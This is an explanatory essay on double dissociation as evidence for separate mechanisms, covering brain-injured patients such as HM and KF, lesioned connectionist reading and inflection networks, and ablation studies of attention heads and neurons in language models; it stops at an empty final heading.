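# Double dissociation: inferring separate mechanisms from damage, in brains and in neural networks

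## What is a double dissociation, and why does it count for more than a single one?

In a double dissociation, damage at one place impairs task A and spares task B, while damage at another place impairs B and spares A. A single dissociation is only one of these two results. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries change thought and behaviour, have used double dissociations since the 1950s as evidence that two abilities depend on separable mechanisms. More recently, researchers studying how artificial neural networks work have begun to look for the same pattern by disabling parts of a network and testing what it can no longer do.

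Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the principle to the physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are separate if each can break down without the other. They credit the first clear working definition to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber.

### Teuber's problem

Teuber started from the known fact that damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), a philosopher's study of the inference, separates two questions in Teuber's discussion, and answering yes to either leaves the other open. One is whether visual discrimination depends only on this area. The other is whether this area serves only visual discrimination.

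Teuber had reason to be careful, because years of damaging rats' brains had left the psychologist Karl Lashley sceptical that functions are confined to distinct regions. He did find some that depended on one region. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only when he destroyed the area striata, but they lost the habit of running a maze when he destroyed any region of that size. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while rats could lose as much as half of the cortex and still run a simpler one. So a lesion (damage to part of a brain) can impair a task that depends on the whole cortex. It can also impair one task and spare another that uses the same tissue, because the harder task needs more of it.

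This second possibility makes a single dissociation weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Suppose that people with temporal-lobe damage discriminate poorly by sight but well by touch. The temporal lobes might handle vision while other areas handle touch, but Teuber pointed out that both might depend on the temporal lobes, with vision the more vulnerable of the two. A little damage would then impair vision and spare touch, much as it impairs performance on the complex maze but not on the simple one.

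The objection fails if a second patient, with damage elsewhere, discriminates normally by sight but poorly by touch. If touch were simply more resistant to damage than vision, no injury should impair touch and leave vision intact. The second patient's normal vision also suggests that the area vision depends on does not extend to that patient's lesion. Together, the two cases support the view that vision depends on an area that touch does not use, and that touch depends on an area that vision does not use. They do not show that the temporal lobes serve vision alone. Teuber had no evidence about whether temporal damage also impairs the discrimination of sound patterns, and a comparison with touch could not provide it.

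### Two patients with opposite memory losses

The best-known human example concerns memory. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from HM, a young man with disabling epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that HM's IQ afterwards was 112, slightly higher than before, and that he struck casual observers as fairly normal. But he could not learn his family's new address, he read the same magazines repeatedly without finding them familiar, and half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored zero on the hard pairs and did not improve with practice.

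HM could still hold a little material in mind for a short time. Davies reports that his digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat back in order, was six forwards and five backwards. Scoville and Milner found that their most severely affected patients could retain a three-figure number for several minutes if nothing distracted them. HM did badly at repeating stories and drawings immediately after he had heard or seen them, but this need not mean that his short-term memory had failed, since a story is much longer than six items. Consistent with this, Corsi's McGill University thesis cites a 1966 finding by Drachman and Arbit that patients with this kind of damage have normal immediate memory but cannot learn a series that exceeds their span.

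The leading theory of the time could explain HM's case. It held that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. Long-term learning would therefore need everything short-term memory needs, plus something more, which the theory could say HM had lost. But it could not explain a patient with severely impaired short-term memory who learned normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice called this "theoretically impossible" when his colleague Elizabeth Warrington first suggested that she had found such a patient.

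The patient was KF, a man of 28 who had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, found that he could repeat two digits on a good attempt, but only one reliably. His long-term learning looked ordinary. He learned a list of ten words in seven trials, compared with an average of nine for healthy people, and two months later he still recalled seven of the words. On the same word-pair test that HM had failed, he scored 14.5, against a mean of 15.72 for his age group.

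Warrington and Shallice devote much of the paper to testing more ordinary explanations for KF's poor span. He seemed to hear the digits correctly. When they read out lists of twenty numbers and asked him to tap at a particular one, he caught all twenty targets and made one false tap in sixty. Trouble speaking didn't seem to be the cause either, because pointing to the digits on a card gave no better results overall than saying them. He also did clearly better when he saw the digits than when he heard them, so "short-term memory" is too broad a name for what he had lost. They decided it was a store for words and digits that a person hears.

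They called KF and the amnesic patients a double dissociation within the memory system. If long-term learning can continue at a normal rate when the short-term store is nearly gone, some route into long-term memory must bypass that store. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called KF's case the "most devastating evidence" against the idea that the short-term store serves as the mind's general workspace.

### From places in the brain to components of the mind

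HM and KF had damage in different places, so they satisfy Teuber's definition. But psychologists drew conclusions from them mostly about memory stores and the routes between them, rather than about places in the brain. This was typical of cognitive neuropsychology, a field that took shape in the 1960s and uses brain-injured patients to test theories of how the normal mind works. Its definition of a double dissociation drops Teuber's requirement that the two lesions lie at different sites. It requires only that one patient is impaired on task A but not B and another is impaired on B but not A, even if nobody knows where either injury is.

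The inference is about modules rather than locations. In this literature, a module is usually just a component that makes a partly independent contribution to what the system does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word more strictly, for a component with a cluster of further properties, and a double dissociation was never meant to show that a component has all of them.

Cognitive neuropsychologists have to make several assumptions to infer the design of the normal mind from two injured people, and Davies sets these out. They assume that the mind has such components. They also assume that injury can weaken or delete a component but does not build new ones or rearrange the rest. (Patients do find workarounds, but these can use old components in new ways.) Finally, they assume that all healthy people share one architecture, since otherwise HM's and KF's memories might have been organised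 differently before their injuries.

A dissociation can be misleading. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists reorganisation after injury and differences between people before it among the possible causes. Shallice answered that findings from patients agree well with findings from healthy people in the areas where researchers have studied both closely, which would be surprising if misleading dissociations were common.

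The data on lesion sites are less clear-cut. In *Lesions that do or do not impair digit span*, a study of 816 stroke survivors, 222 people had impaired digit spans, and about 90 per cent of those had damage to a set of five small regions in the left hemisphere. Yet even complete destruction of one or more of these regions did not consistently cause a lasting impairment. Some people may have recovered by using other tissue, or their brains may have been laid out differently to begin with. Neither possibility would refute the idea of a shared architecture, which concerns the components and not their locations, but both make it risky to infer the architecture from a map of lesions.

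### Resource artefacts

The vulnerability objection also has a more general form, which a second patient does not automatically answer. If a single system carries out two tasks and damage reduces its capacity, performance on the two tasks may decline at different rates. Shallice, who worked out this objection in a 1988 book, called a dissociation that arises this way a resource artefact. A mild example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would propose separate brain systems for common and rare words on that basis.

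This readily explains a single dissociation and, less obviously, can also produce what looks like a double one. Let *r* be the system's remaining capacity, from 0 (destroyed) to 1 (intact). Performance on Task I holds up well under moderate damage and then collapses, with a score of 95 at *r* = 0.7 but only 5 at *r* = 0.2. The score on Task II is 100*r*, so it falls in proportion to capacity. Suppose patient A has mild damage (*r* = 0.7) and patient B has severe damage (*r* = 0.2).

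| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (*r* = 0.7) | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B (*r* = 0.2) | 5 | 20 |

The rows show opposite patterns, with A much better at Task I than at Task II and B better at Task II than at Task I. Someone who compared only each patient's own results on the two tasks might infer two mechanisms, although the example was built with one. The example is not contrived. Bates and colleagues describe a similar case, with patients at 75 and 30 per cent of capacity, and note that S-shaped curves like the one for Task I are common in research on attention.

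The columns show that A beats B on both tasks. If two patients differ only in the capacity of one shared system, and losing capacity never improves performance, the patient with more capacity must score at least as well on both tasks, whatever the exact shapes of the curves. Shallice therefore requires a crossover, in which each patient also beats the other on the task that he or she is better at. Here B would have to score above 70 on Task II, which is impossible with *r* = 0.2.

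Teuber's requirement that each patient be normal on one task and impaired on the other nearly ensures a real crossover, but it depends on where the line falls between normal and impaired. Suppose that 80 counts as normal on Task II, and A scores 79 while B scores 81. A is classed as impaired and B as normal, but the two-point difference could easily be noise, in which case there is no real crossover. The differences between the patients must be larger than chance would produce. Bates and colleagues add that whether they are depends on how reliable the tests are and on how strongly scores on the two are normally correlated.

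HM and KF show a clear double dissociation, because each outperformed the other on one task. HM could repeat six digits and KF only two, but KF learned word pairs almost as well as the average person his age, while HM learned none of the hard ones. Differences in a single "memory capacity" could not produce this result, however unevenly performance on each task rose with that capacity.

A recent study found a crossover that supports separate mechanisms even though it doesn't meet Teuber's own criterion. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025), in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, tested nine people who, like KF, had poor spans but could name pictures and understand words normally. Some psychologists, who hold that short-term memory is just the activated part of long-term memory, had suggested that such patients have subtle, overlooked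 problems with words. A tenth participant, HS, had obvious problems with words, naming only 10 pictures out of 20 where the others named 18 or more. Yet she repeated 39 of 60 digit lists correctly, against an average of 24 for the nine. Her span was still below normal (healthy controls averaged 55), so she was not "spared" in Teuber's sense. But she did significantly better than the nine as a group, and than six of them individually. If trouble with words shortened the span, she should have done worst of all on the digit lists.

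The result is good evidence against that explanation, but, as the researchers acknowledge, several models that propose different mechanisms for short-term memory remain possible.

The crossover argument assumes that damage never improves performance. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued that one process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones. If each patient or condition is plotted as a point, with the Task I score on one axis and the Task II score on the other, a crossover between two patients gives two points on a downward slope. A single process could produce that slope if losing it improved performance on one of the tasks. Dunn and Kirsner therefore proposed a more demanding pattern, the reversed association, in which the relation between the scores rises in one stretch and falls in another. Showing this takes at least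 three points. In most studies of brain injury, it is reasonable to assume that damage does not improve performance, so a crossover is enough to rule out a single shared capacity.

### What a crossover leaves open

A double dissociation can rule out a single shared capacity without showing that the two tasks use entirely separate systems, which is its strongest interpretation. The tasks might share most of their components and differ in a few. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater describes a case in which the mechanisms for two tasks overlap almost completely.

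Two tasks can show a double dissociation even when they use the same components. Suppose a system has two components, and Task I gets nine-tenths of its score from the first and one-tenth from the second, while Task II has the reverse proportions. A patient who keeps all of the first component and only 30 per cent of the second will score 93 on Task I and 37 on Task II. A patient with the reverse damage will have the reverse scores, which completes a full crossover. It is sound to infer some separateness from this result, since the system does have two components, but it would be a mistake to label either one "the Task I module", because both tasks use both.

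Shallice gave an example that goes further because it involves no discrete components. Injuries to the visual system can leave a person with a blind spot. One patient might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and be blind at 15 degrees, while another might show the reverse. Together they form a perfect double dissociation. But the cells that respond to light at 9 degrees do the same job as those that respond at 15 degrees, and both belong to one continuous map. The patients have lost different regions of that map, but nobody would want to say they have lost different faculties.

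Teuber had written that double dissociation is what one needs for "conclusive proof" that a function is specific to an area. If he meant logical proof, the blind spots show that he was wrong. Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote as early as 1968 that the pattern is logically insufficient for the inference. He later called it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Davies largely agrees, and doubts that many neuropsychologists ever believed otherwise. He thinks they infer the explanation that best fits the evidence as a whole, as other scientists do. KF's case made the one-route theory of long-term memory much harder to defend, though it did not prove that there are two routes.

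How much a double dissociation should count for therefore depends on how plausible the rival explanations are, which is hard to judge in a human brain because nobody knows exactly how it is organized. Artificial neural networks make this easier to judge because researchers know their design. These networks are computer programs made of many simple units, joined by numerical connections that training adjusts until the network can do a task. Researchers can disable chosen units or connections and see which abilities suffer. They call this lesioning in small simulations of human abilities and ablation in large trained systems such as language models. They can then compare the pattern of damage with the network's known design. Some networks with no module reserved for either task have still produced double dissociations.

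## Can one neural network without separate modules produce a double dissociation?

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) argues that a network without separate modules can produce a double dissociation. The psychologist David Plaut damaged a small simulation of reading in two different places and got opposite deficits in reading abstract and concrete words, although no part of the network was reserved for either kind. He and Tim Shallice had built the simulation to explain a puzzling set of patients. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) describes these patients.

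PW had deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain injuries misread words as others with related meanings, for example reading "river" as "ocean". Most people with deep dyslexia read concrete words, like "table", much better than abstract ones, like "justice". PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. KF, the man with the very poor digit span, had the same problem, with 73 and 14 per cent. CAV showed the opposite pattern, reading 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones. He failed on words like "milk" and "tree" but managed "applause", "evidence" and "inferior".

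PW and CAV form a clear crossover, although the comparison is rough because their scores come from separate studies. PW scored 31 points higher than CAV on concrete words, and CAV scored 42 points higher than PW on abstract words. An obvious explanation is that the brain handles concrete and abstract meanings in separate systems, and that each man had damage to a different one.

### A reading network with two pathways

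Plaut and Shallice used a connectionist network, a small artificial neural network built to model a human ability. It converted a word's spelling to its meaning, and then its meaning to its sound. Its vocabulary was 40 words, half concrete and half abstract, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". A pattern of activity over 98 units represented each word's meaning, with each unit standing for one feature, such as being alive or having a duration. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words had 4.7, based on earlier evidence that people find it easier to think of things to say about the meanings of concrete words.

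The network reached a meaning in two stages. A direct pathway ran from the spelling units through ten hidden units to the meaning units, producing a rough version of the meaning. The meaning units also exchanged activity with ten clean-up units, and over several cycles this loop moved the rough version towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. The loop helps because a network tends to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, but words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot", often have unrelated meanings. With clean-up, two words can start from similar rough versions and still end up at different meanings.

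The more features a word has, the more help it gets from the loop. A concrete word switches on many meaning units, which drive the clean-up units strongly. An abstract word switches on few, so it depends more on the direct pathway.

Removing some of the connections from spelling units to hidden units makes the first version of every meaning worse. Clean-up can still repair many of the concrete words but does little for the abstract ones, so the network performs like PW. Mild or moderate damage to the clean-up pathway hurts both kinds of word about equally. Severe damage removes the support that most concrete words need, but the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words without it. The network then performs like CAV, a result Plaut and Shallice had not expected. In the pair of lesions that Davies describes from the 1995 paper, Plaut removed 20 per cent of the spelling-to-hidden connections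 in one and 70 per cent of the connections from meaning units to clean-up units in the other.

Plaut and Shallice answer "yes, but not simply" to the objection that the designers built the result in by giving concrete words more features. The intact network read concrete and abstract words equally well, and it was not obvious from the feature counts that damage in two places would have opposite effects.

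One could correctly infer from the double dissociation that the network has two components that matter to different degrees for the two tasks, but not that it has separate stores for concrete and abstract meanings, because all the connections took part in reading both kinds of word. The network is a working version of the two-component system described earlier.

Plaut's other finding, that damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, is harder to accommodate. He repeated each lesion many times, removing the same proportion of connections from the same pathway but choosing them at random each time. Damage to the direct pathway mostly hurt abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mostly hurt concrete ones, but some lesions to each pathway had the opposite effect. Two patients with equally severe damage to the same pathway could therefore form a double dissociation. Plaut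 warned against drawing conclusions from single patients because each patient shows only one of the outcomes that similar damage could have had.

### A simpler network

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested whether this would happen in a network with fewer parts that could specialise. They left out the hidden units and the clean-up units. Spelling units connected directly to meaning units, and every meaning unit connected to every other, which let the network clean up meanings without separate units. They trained ten such networks on 80 words until concrete and abstract words were about equally accurate, then made ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients. They randomly removed between 10 and 80 per cent of either the connections from spelling to meaning or those among the meaning units.

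Damage to the spelling-to-meaning connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units hurt concrete words more, except in a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. Even this very simple network had developed some specialisation, which the researchers call "partial modularity".

Their definition of a dissociation is very loose. They measured the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of features, and counted a double dissociation if this distance was larger for abstract words in some simulated patients and larger for concrete words in others. They set no minimum difference, so practically every damaged network counts as having one deficit or the other, because two distances are almost never exactly equal. If most of the networks do worse on one type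 of word, a few that do slightly worse on the other are enough for a double dissociation. By contrast, PW and CAV differed by 30 or 40 points on each task.

The measure may also exaggerate the network's difficulty with concrete words. If damage turned off every meaning unit, a word with sixteen features would be twice as far from its correct pattern as a word with four, simply because it had more features to lose.

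### When single units act as modules

In a study also published in 1995, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached the opposite conclusion from Plaut. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reviews and extends that work. The networks had to learn a large set of items that followed a rule and a small set of exceptions. In small networks, damage could impair either set more than the other. In larger networks, only single dissociations remained, with the exceptions failing first. Items that follow the same rule reinforce one another during training, so the network can withstand more damage before it gets them wrong.

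The small networks behaved erratically because losing a single hidden unit could reverse a response. An output unit adds up positive and negative contributions from the hidden units, and its response depends on the total. If one hidden unit contributes +5 and the others together contribute −4, the total is +1, and removing that one unit changes it to −4, which reverses the response. The unit is in effect a module for whichever items depend on it. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units trained on the same task. Many single contributions in the 30-unit network were much larger than the totals they fed into, but very few were in the 100-unit network. He concluded that a trustworthy simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for learning the task.

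This casts some doubt on the variation between equal lesions in Plaut's network, which had only ten hidden units in the direct pathway and ten clean-up units for meaning. It may also apply to the 2024 network. Each word in that network activates only three or four letter units, so a meaning unit receives spelling information through at most four active connections, and losing one matters a good deal. There are about twice as many connections among the meaning units overall. When Malharin and colleagues damaged those, the simulated patients varied less and the double dissociation almost disappeared. This fits Bullinaria's argument, although the researchers did not test it by changing the network's size.

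The size of the network does not explain the main contrast between Plaut's two pathways, and Bullinaria doesn't claim that it does. He agrees that the pathways contribute differently to the two kinds of word and that damaging them has opposite effects. He thinks the only disagreement is about whether to call them modules, and he suggests that everyone might be better off avoiding the word. This seems largely right. Plaut was arguing against modules in the strict sense of sealed-off components each dedicated to one function, and his two pathways are modules in the looser sense common in neuropsychology. But the choice of word does not settle whether lesions within a single pathway can have opposite effects. On Bullinaria's account, they should not in a large enough network.

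Bullinaria found an exception to his own generalization. Items resist damage better if they are trained often or follow a rule. When he trained a network on irregular items about 30 times as often as on regular ones, these two kinds of protection nearly balanced. The network then lost mostly regular items after light damage and mostly irregular ones after heavy damage. Removing hidden units shifted the balance at a different rate than removing connections, so by choosing the amount of each he could produce a full crossover between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. The argument that one shared capacity cannot produce a crossover does not rule this out, because two kinds of damage need not lie on a single scale.

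Languages contain something like the mixture this result requires. Irregular words that people seldom use tend to die out or become regular, so the ones that survive are mostly common. This counters a worry, which Bullinaria raises himself, that a result needing such careful balancing may be too contrived to matter for real patients.

### Opposite deficits from 1,065 similar lesions

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, kept the kind and amount of damage constant and varied only which connections they cut. Their network took the sound of a one-syllable English word and produced its plural or past tense, using the same 200 hidden units for regular forms like "houses" and irregular ones like "mice". They lesioned one trained network 1,065 times, each time starting from the intact version and cutting a random 3 per cent of its connections.

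The scores after damage formed lopsided bell curves. Most lesions did moderate harm to everything. A few did far more harm to irregular nouns than to regular verbs, and a few did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett argue that double dissociations like these are just the tails of the distribution, where an unusually good score on one task coincides by chance with an unusually bad score on the other.

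Some of the variation arose because there were so few irregular nouns. The vocabulary contained 26, and the intact network got only 20 of them right. Scores after damage were percentages of that starting level, so each noun lost lowered the score by five points, and a lesion that happened to affect five nouns would lower it by 25. Regular verbs would show the same drop only if about 200 words were lost, so small numbers cannot explain the variation there. Some scores also rose above 100 per cent, because the damage happened to correct mistakes that the intact network made. The crossover argument assumes that damage never helps, and this did not always hold in this network.

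Juola and Plunkett compare their lesions to the patients a neurologist sees in an emergency ward. Most have an unremarkable mixture of problems, and the ones who end up in journals are the striking exceptions. An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can do. Suppose that damage lowers two scores by the same amount on average, that each score varies from lesion to lesion with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the two correlate at 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

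√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10) = 10 points.

A gap of more than 25 points in a given direction is then more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. Among 1,065 lesions, about seven would show such a gap in favour of the first task and about seven in favour of the second. Someone who published one lesion from each group would appear to have a textbook double dissociation. It would nearly always be a crossover too, so requiring a crossover does not protect against selective reporting.

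A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies describes, used a network that was at least 96 per cent correct on every type of word before damage. They made 13,720 random lesions, each removing one per cent of the connections. They counted a dissociation only if the network kept at least 95 per cent of its original performance on one type of word and no more than 50 per cent on the other. By this standard, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one did the reverse. So a single network can produce a strict double dissociation, but this one depended on just one lesion.

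### How unusual is the pair?

One remedy is to estimate how often such cases would occur anyway, given how strongly the two scores are correlated. Bates and colleagues plot the scores of a large group of patients and use the correlation to draw an ellipse that should contain, say, 90 per cent of them. If the two tests are strongly correlated, the ellipse is narrow. A patient with two unexceptional scores can then fall outside it because the scores differ, while a patient who does very badly on both tests can fall inside.

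They tried this with 157 patients in Rome who had named pictures of objects and actions, since some researchers think that nouns and verbs depend on different parts of the brain. The correlation between the two scores was 0.84. If the scores had been unrelated, about nine patients should have been at least one standard deviation above average on one test and at least one below on the other, but none were. Ten patients fell outside the 90 per cent ellipse, and a search for extreme scores would have missed them. But if scores are normally distributed, about sixteen of the 157 should fall outside such an ellipse by definition, so finding ten is no evidence that nouns and verbs have separate mechanisms, even if some of the ten look striking individually.

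A researcher can damage the same network thousands of times and report the whole distribution of results, but cannot repeat CAV's injury on identical copies of CAV's brain.

Davies accepts that the simulations refute any rule for inferring separate modules directly from a double dissociation. But he doesn't think this undermines neuropsychology, because he thinks neuropsychologists were looking for the best explanation all along. He notes that reaction times don't prove theories either, yet nobody writes papers saying they don't mean much. In his view, the simulations gave neuropsychologists serious alternatives to separate modules. When theories were diagrams of boxes and arrows, a diagram with a separate box for each task was often the only one that offered any explanation of a double dissociation, so it was accepted almost by default.

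Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how the competition should work. Let DD be the double dissociation:

P(two routes | DD) / P(one route | DD) = [P(DD | two routes) / P(DD | one route)] × [P(two routes) / P(one route)]

The last term is how plausible the two theories were beforehand. The term before it compares how likely the result is under each theory, which determines how far the result should shift opinion. The study with 13,720 lesions gives an estimate for the one-route theory. Its lesions form about 94 million pairs, of which 126, or about 1.3 in a million, are strict double dissociations. For the two-route theory, Davies suggests training a network with one route for regular verbs and another for irregular ones, then damaging it at random in the same way. If double dissociations were more common in that network, finding one would support the two-route theory, though other evidence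 could still outweigh it.

The figure of 1.3 in a million applies to two lesions picked at random, not to two patients whom researchers noticed because their deficits were opposite. Researchers with thousands of patients to search through are likely to find even a very rare pair. Counting how often each deficit occurs may be more informative. Plunkett and Bandelow argued that a one-route network should produce one deficit much more often than the other, as theirs did by 126 to 1, while a two-route theory doesn't require such an imbalance. By the time Plaut and Shallice published *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), researchers had described more than thirty people with deep dyslexia and only one person, CAV, who read abstract words better than concrete ones. This imbalance is weak evidence for a shared system, because strokes and head injuries do not damage the brain evenly and may tend to miss whatever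 was damaged in CAV.

A single dissociation can sometimes be strong evidence about which theories can explain a result. Bullinaria mentions a patient, WB, who could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Damaging Bullinaria's one-route reading networks could reproduce the loss of irregular words, but not WB's pattern. Chater argues that a single dissociation can powerfully constrain theories if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it, and he gives WB's type of reading disorder as an example.

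## What have double dissociations shown inside language models?

Psychologists built the small networks of the 1990s to imitate one human ability at a time. Language models are far larger, do many tasks, and were not designed to imitate patients. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It has a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, whose neurons process the information at each token separately.

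### How to look for one

To test whether tasks A and B depend on different components of a model, researchers first score every component for its importance to each task. They disable the top-scoring set for A, perhaps 1 per cent of the components, and measure accuracy on both tasks. Then they restore the model and do the same with the top-scoring set for B. Ideally they also disable random sets of the same size, since losing any 1 per cent of the components might do some harm.

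An ablation damages only what the researchers choose, whereas a stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied. The researchers also know how well the intact model performed, can test every component, and don't have to account for relearning between the damage and the test. But they have to score components on different problems from the ones they use to measure the damage. Otherwise they may find only components that happened to matter for those problems.

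### Two ways to copy a word

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied how language models repeat text that appeared earlier. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears a second time, attention heads called induction heads find the "ax" that followed it the first time and make "ax" more likely to come next. This mechanism can copy any string, including nonsense, but it can't easily explain translation, because the tokens of "pommes de terre" don't match those of "potatoes". The researchers suspected that other heads copy a whole word or name at once.

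To find these concept heads, they wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens appeared twice, with a multi-token word or name after the first copy. They also made a corrupted version with different tokens in the first half, so that there was nothing to copy. They then ran the model on the corrupted version, but at the point just before the word was due, they replaced one head's output with its output from the original prompt. If this made the word's *second* token more likely later on, the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token. To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token's probability.

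Researchers scored every head in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Heads that scored high as token heads did not tend to score high as concept heads. Token heads mostly attended to the token about to be copied, while concept heads mostly attended to the last token of the word.

The researchers then disabled the top heads of each type by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary documents. The model had to complete lists of ten items by repeating them, translating them into English, or giving synonyms or antonyms. The paper reports accuracy only as plotted curves, so this table gives the direction of the results for one model, Llama-2-7b.

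| | Copying nonsense | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Token heads disabled | Fails | Unaffected |
| Concept heads disabled | Unaffected | Accuracy falls |

This is a crossover, so general weakening of the model is unlikely to explain it. Feucht and colleagues did not report a comparison with random heads, but each set of heads partly serves as a control for the other.

The model could still repeat ordinary English words after either ablation. That makes sense if there are two routes, because a model can copy a familiar word either piece by piece or by its meaning. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it should have copied, dropping "not without pleasure" from one and changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, which made PW read "river" as "ocean".

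Not all the other models showed such a clear separation. Llama-3-8b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, but disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also hurt nonsense copying, and disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9b also hurt the meaning tasks. The researchers had no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that the model's two routes may be partly fused because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

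Disabling a third group, called function vector heads, also lowers translation accuracy. Ablation alone could not have revealed how these heads differ from concept heads, so Feucht and colleagues moved each group's outputs from one prompt to another. When they moved the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt to a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt with a different word, the model produced the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they moved the function vector heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but switched to English. Concept heads therefore carry the word's meaning, while function vector heads help determine the output language.

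### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for a much broader division. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a different network in the human brain, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models have a similar division.

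Each model has more than a million feed-forward neurons, too many to disable one at a time on every task. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the importance of all of them at once. Every problem comes in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table", for example, calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The score for each neuron is

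score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores high only if it both responds to the difference between the versions and influences the answer. The score is an approximation because the method assumes the gradient stays constant between the two activations, so the researchers checked it with real ablations.

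For each task, researchers took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model) and disabled them while the model did a different task, replacing their activations with those from the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

The paper compares each domain with the other three combined. The figures are average losses in percentage points.

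| Domain | Own neurons disabled: own tasks | Own neurons disabled: other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons disabled: own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 1.91 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.72 |

Language shows the clearest crossover. Disabling language neurons lowered scores on language tasks by 20.4 points and barely affected other tasks, while disabling other domains' neurons lowered scores on those other tasks and barely affected language. The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker. Disabling social neurons lowered scores on social tasks only about twice as much as disabling other neurons did, and neither comparison for social reasoning was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

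The overall figure of 25.9 makes the effect look more uniform than it is. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19. Some tasks within a domain are also very similar. Eight of the formal tasks are sums with two or three numbers, written in digits or in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Neurons important for one of these tasks would be expected to be important for similar ones, even if they don't serve formal or physical reasoning in general.

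Han and colleagues used neurons from other domains for comparison instead of random ones, which is a harder test because those neurons are known to matter for something. But the separation depends on how many neurons they disable. In one model, disabling the top 5 per cent lowered scores by 43 points on tasks in the same domain and by nearly 17 points on tasks in other domains.

The groups might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Social problems mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials, so neurons that respond to those words could produce the same pattern. The researchers tested this by repeating the analysis of shared neurons on GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of such words, but it got fewer than 10 per cent of the problem pairs right in each reasoning domain. In GPT-2, the analysis separated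 language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

This suggests that the prompts and scoring method alone do not create the groups. However, GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and might lack the groups for other reasons. It also tended to prefer the same answer to both versions of a problem, so attribution patching had little to measure.

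Han and colleagues' direct check on the wording is more convincing. They grouped the tasks by shared neurons and, separately, by prompt similarity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the four domains and 0 is chance, the grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of four similarity measures scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for similarity, but the estimated effect was much smaller with the best measure than with the other three. Similar subject matter probably explains part of the grouping, but not all.

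### Can a model lose language and still reason?

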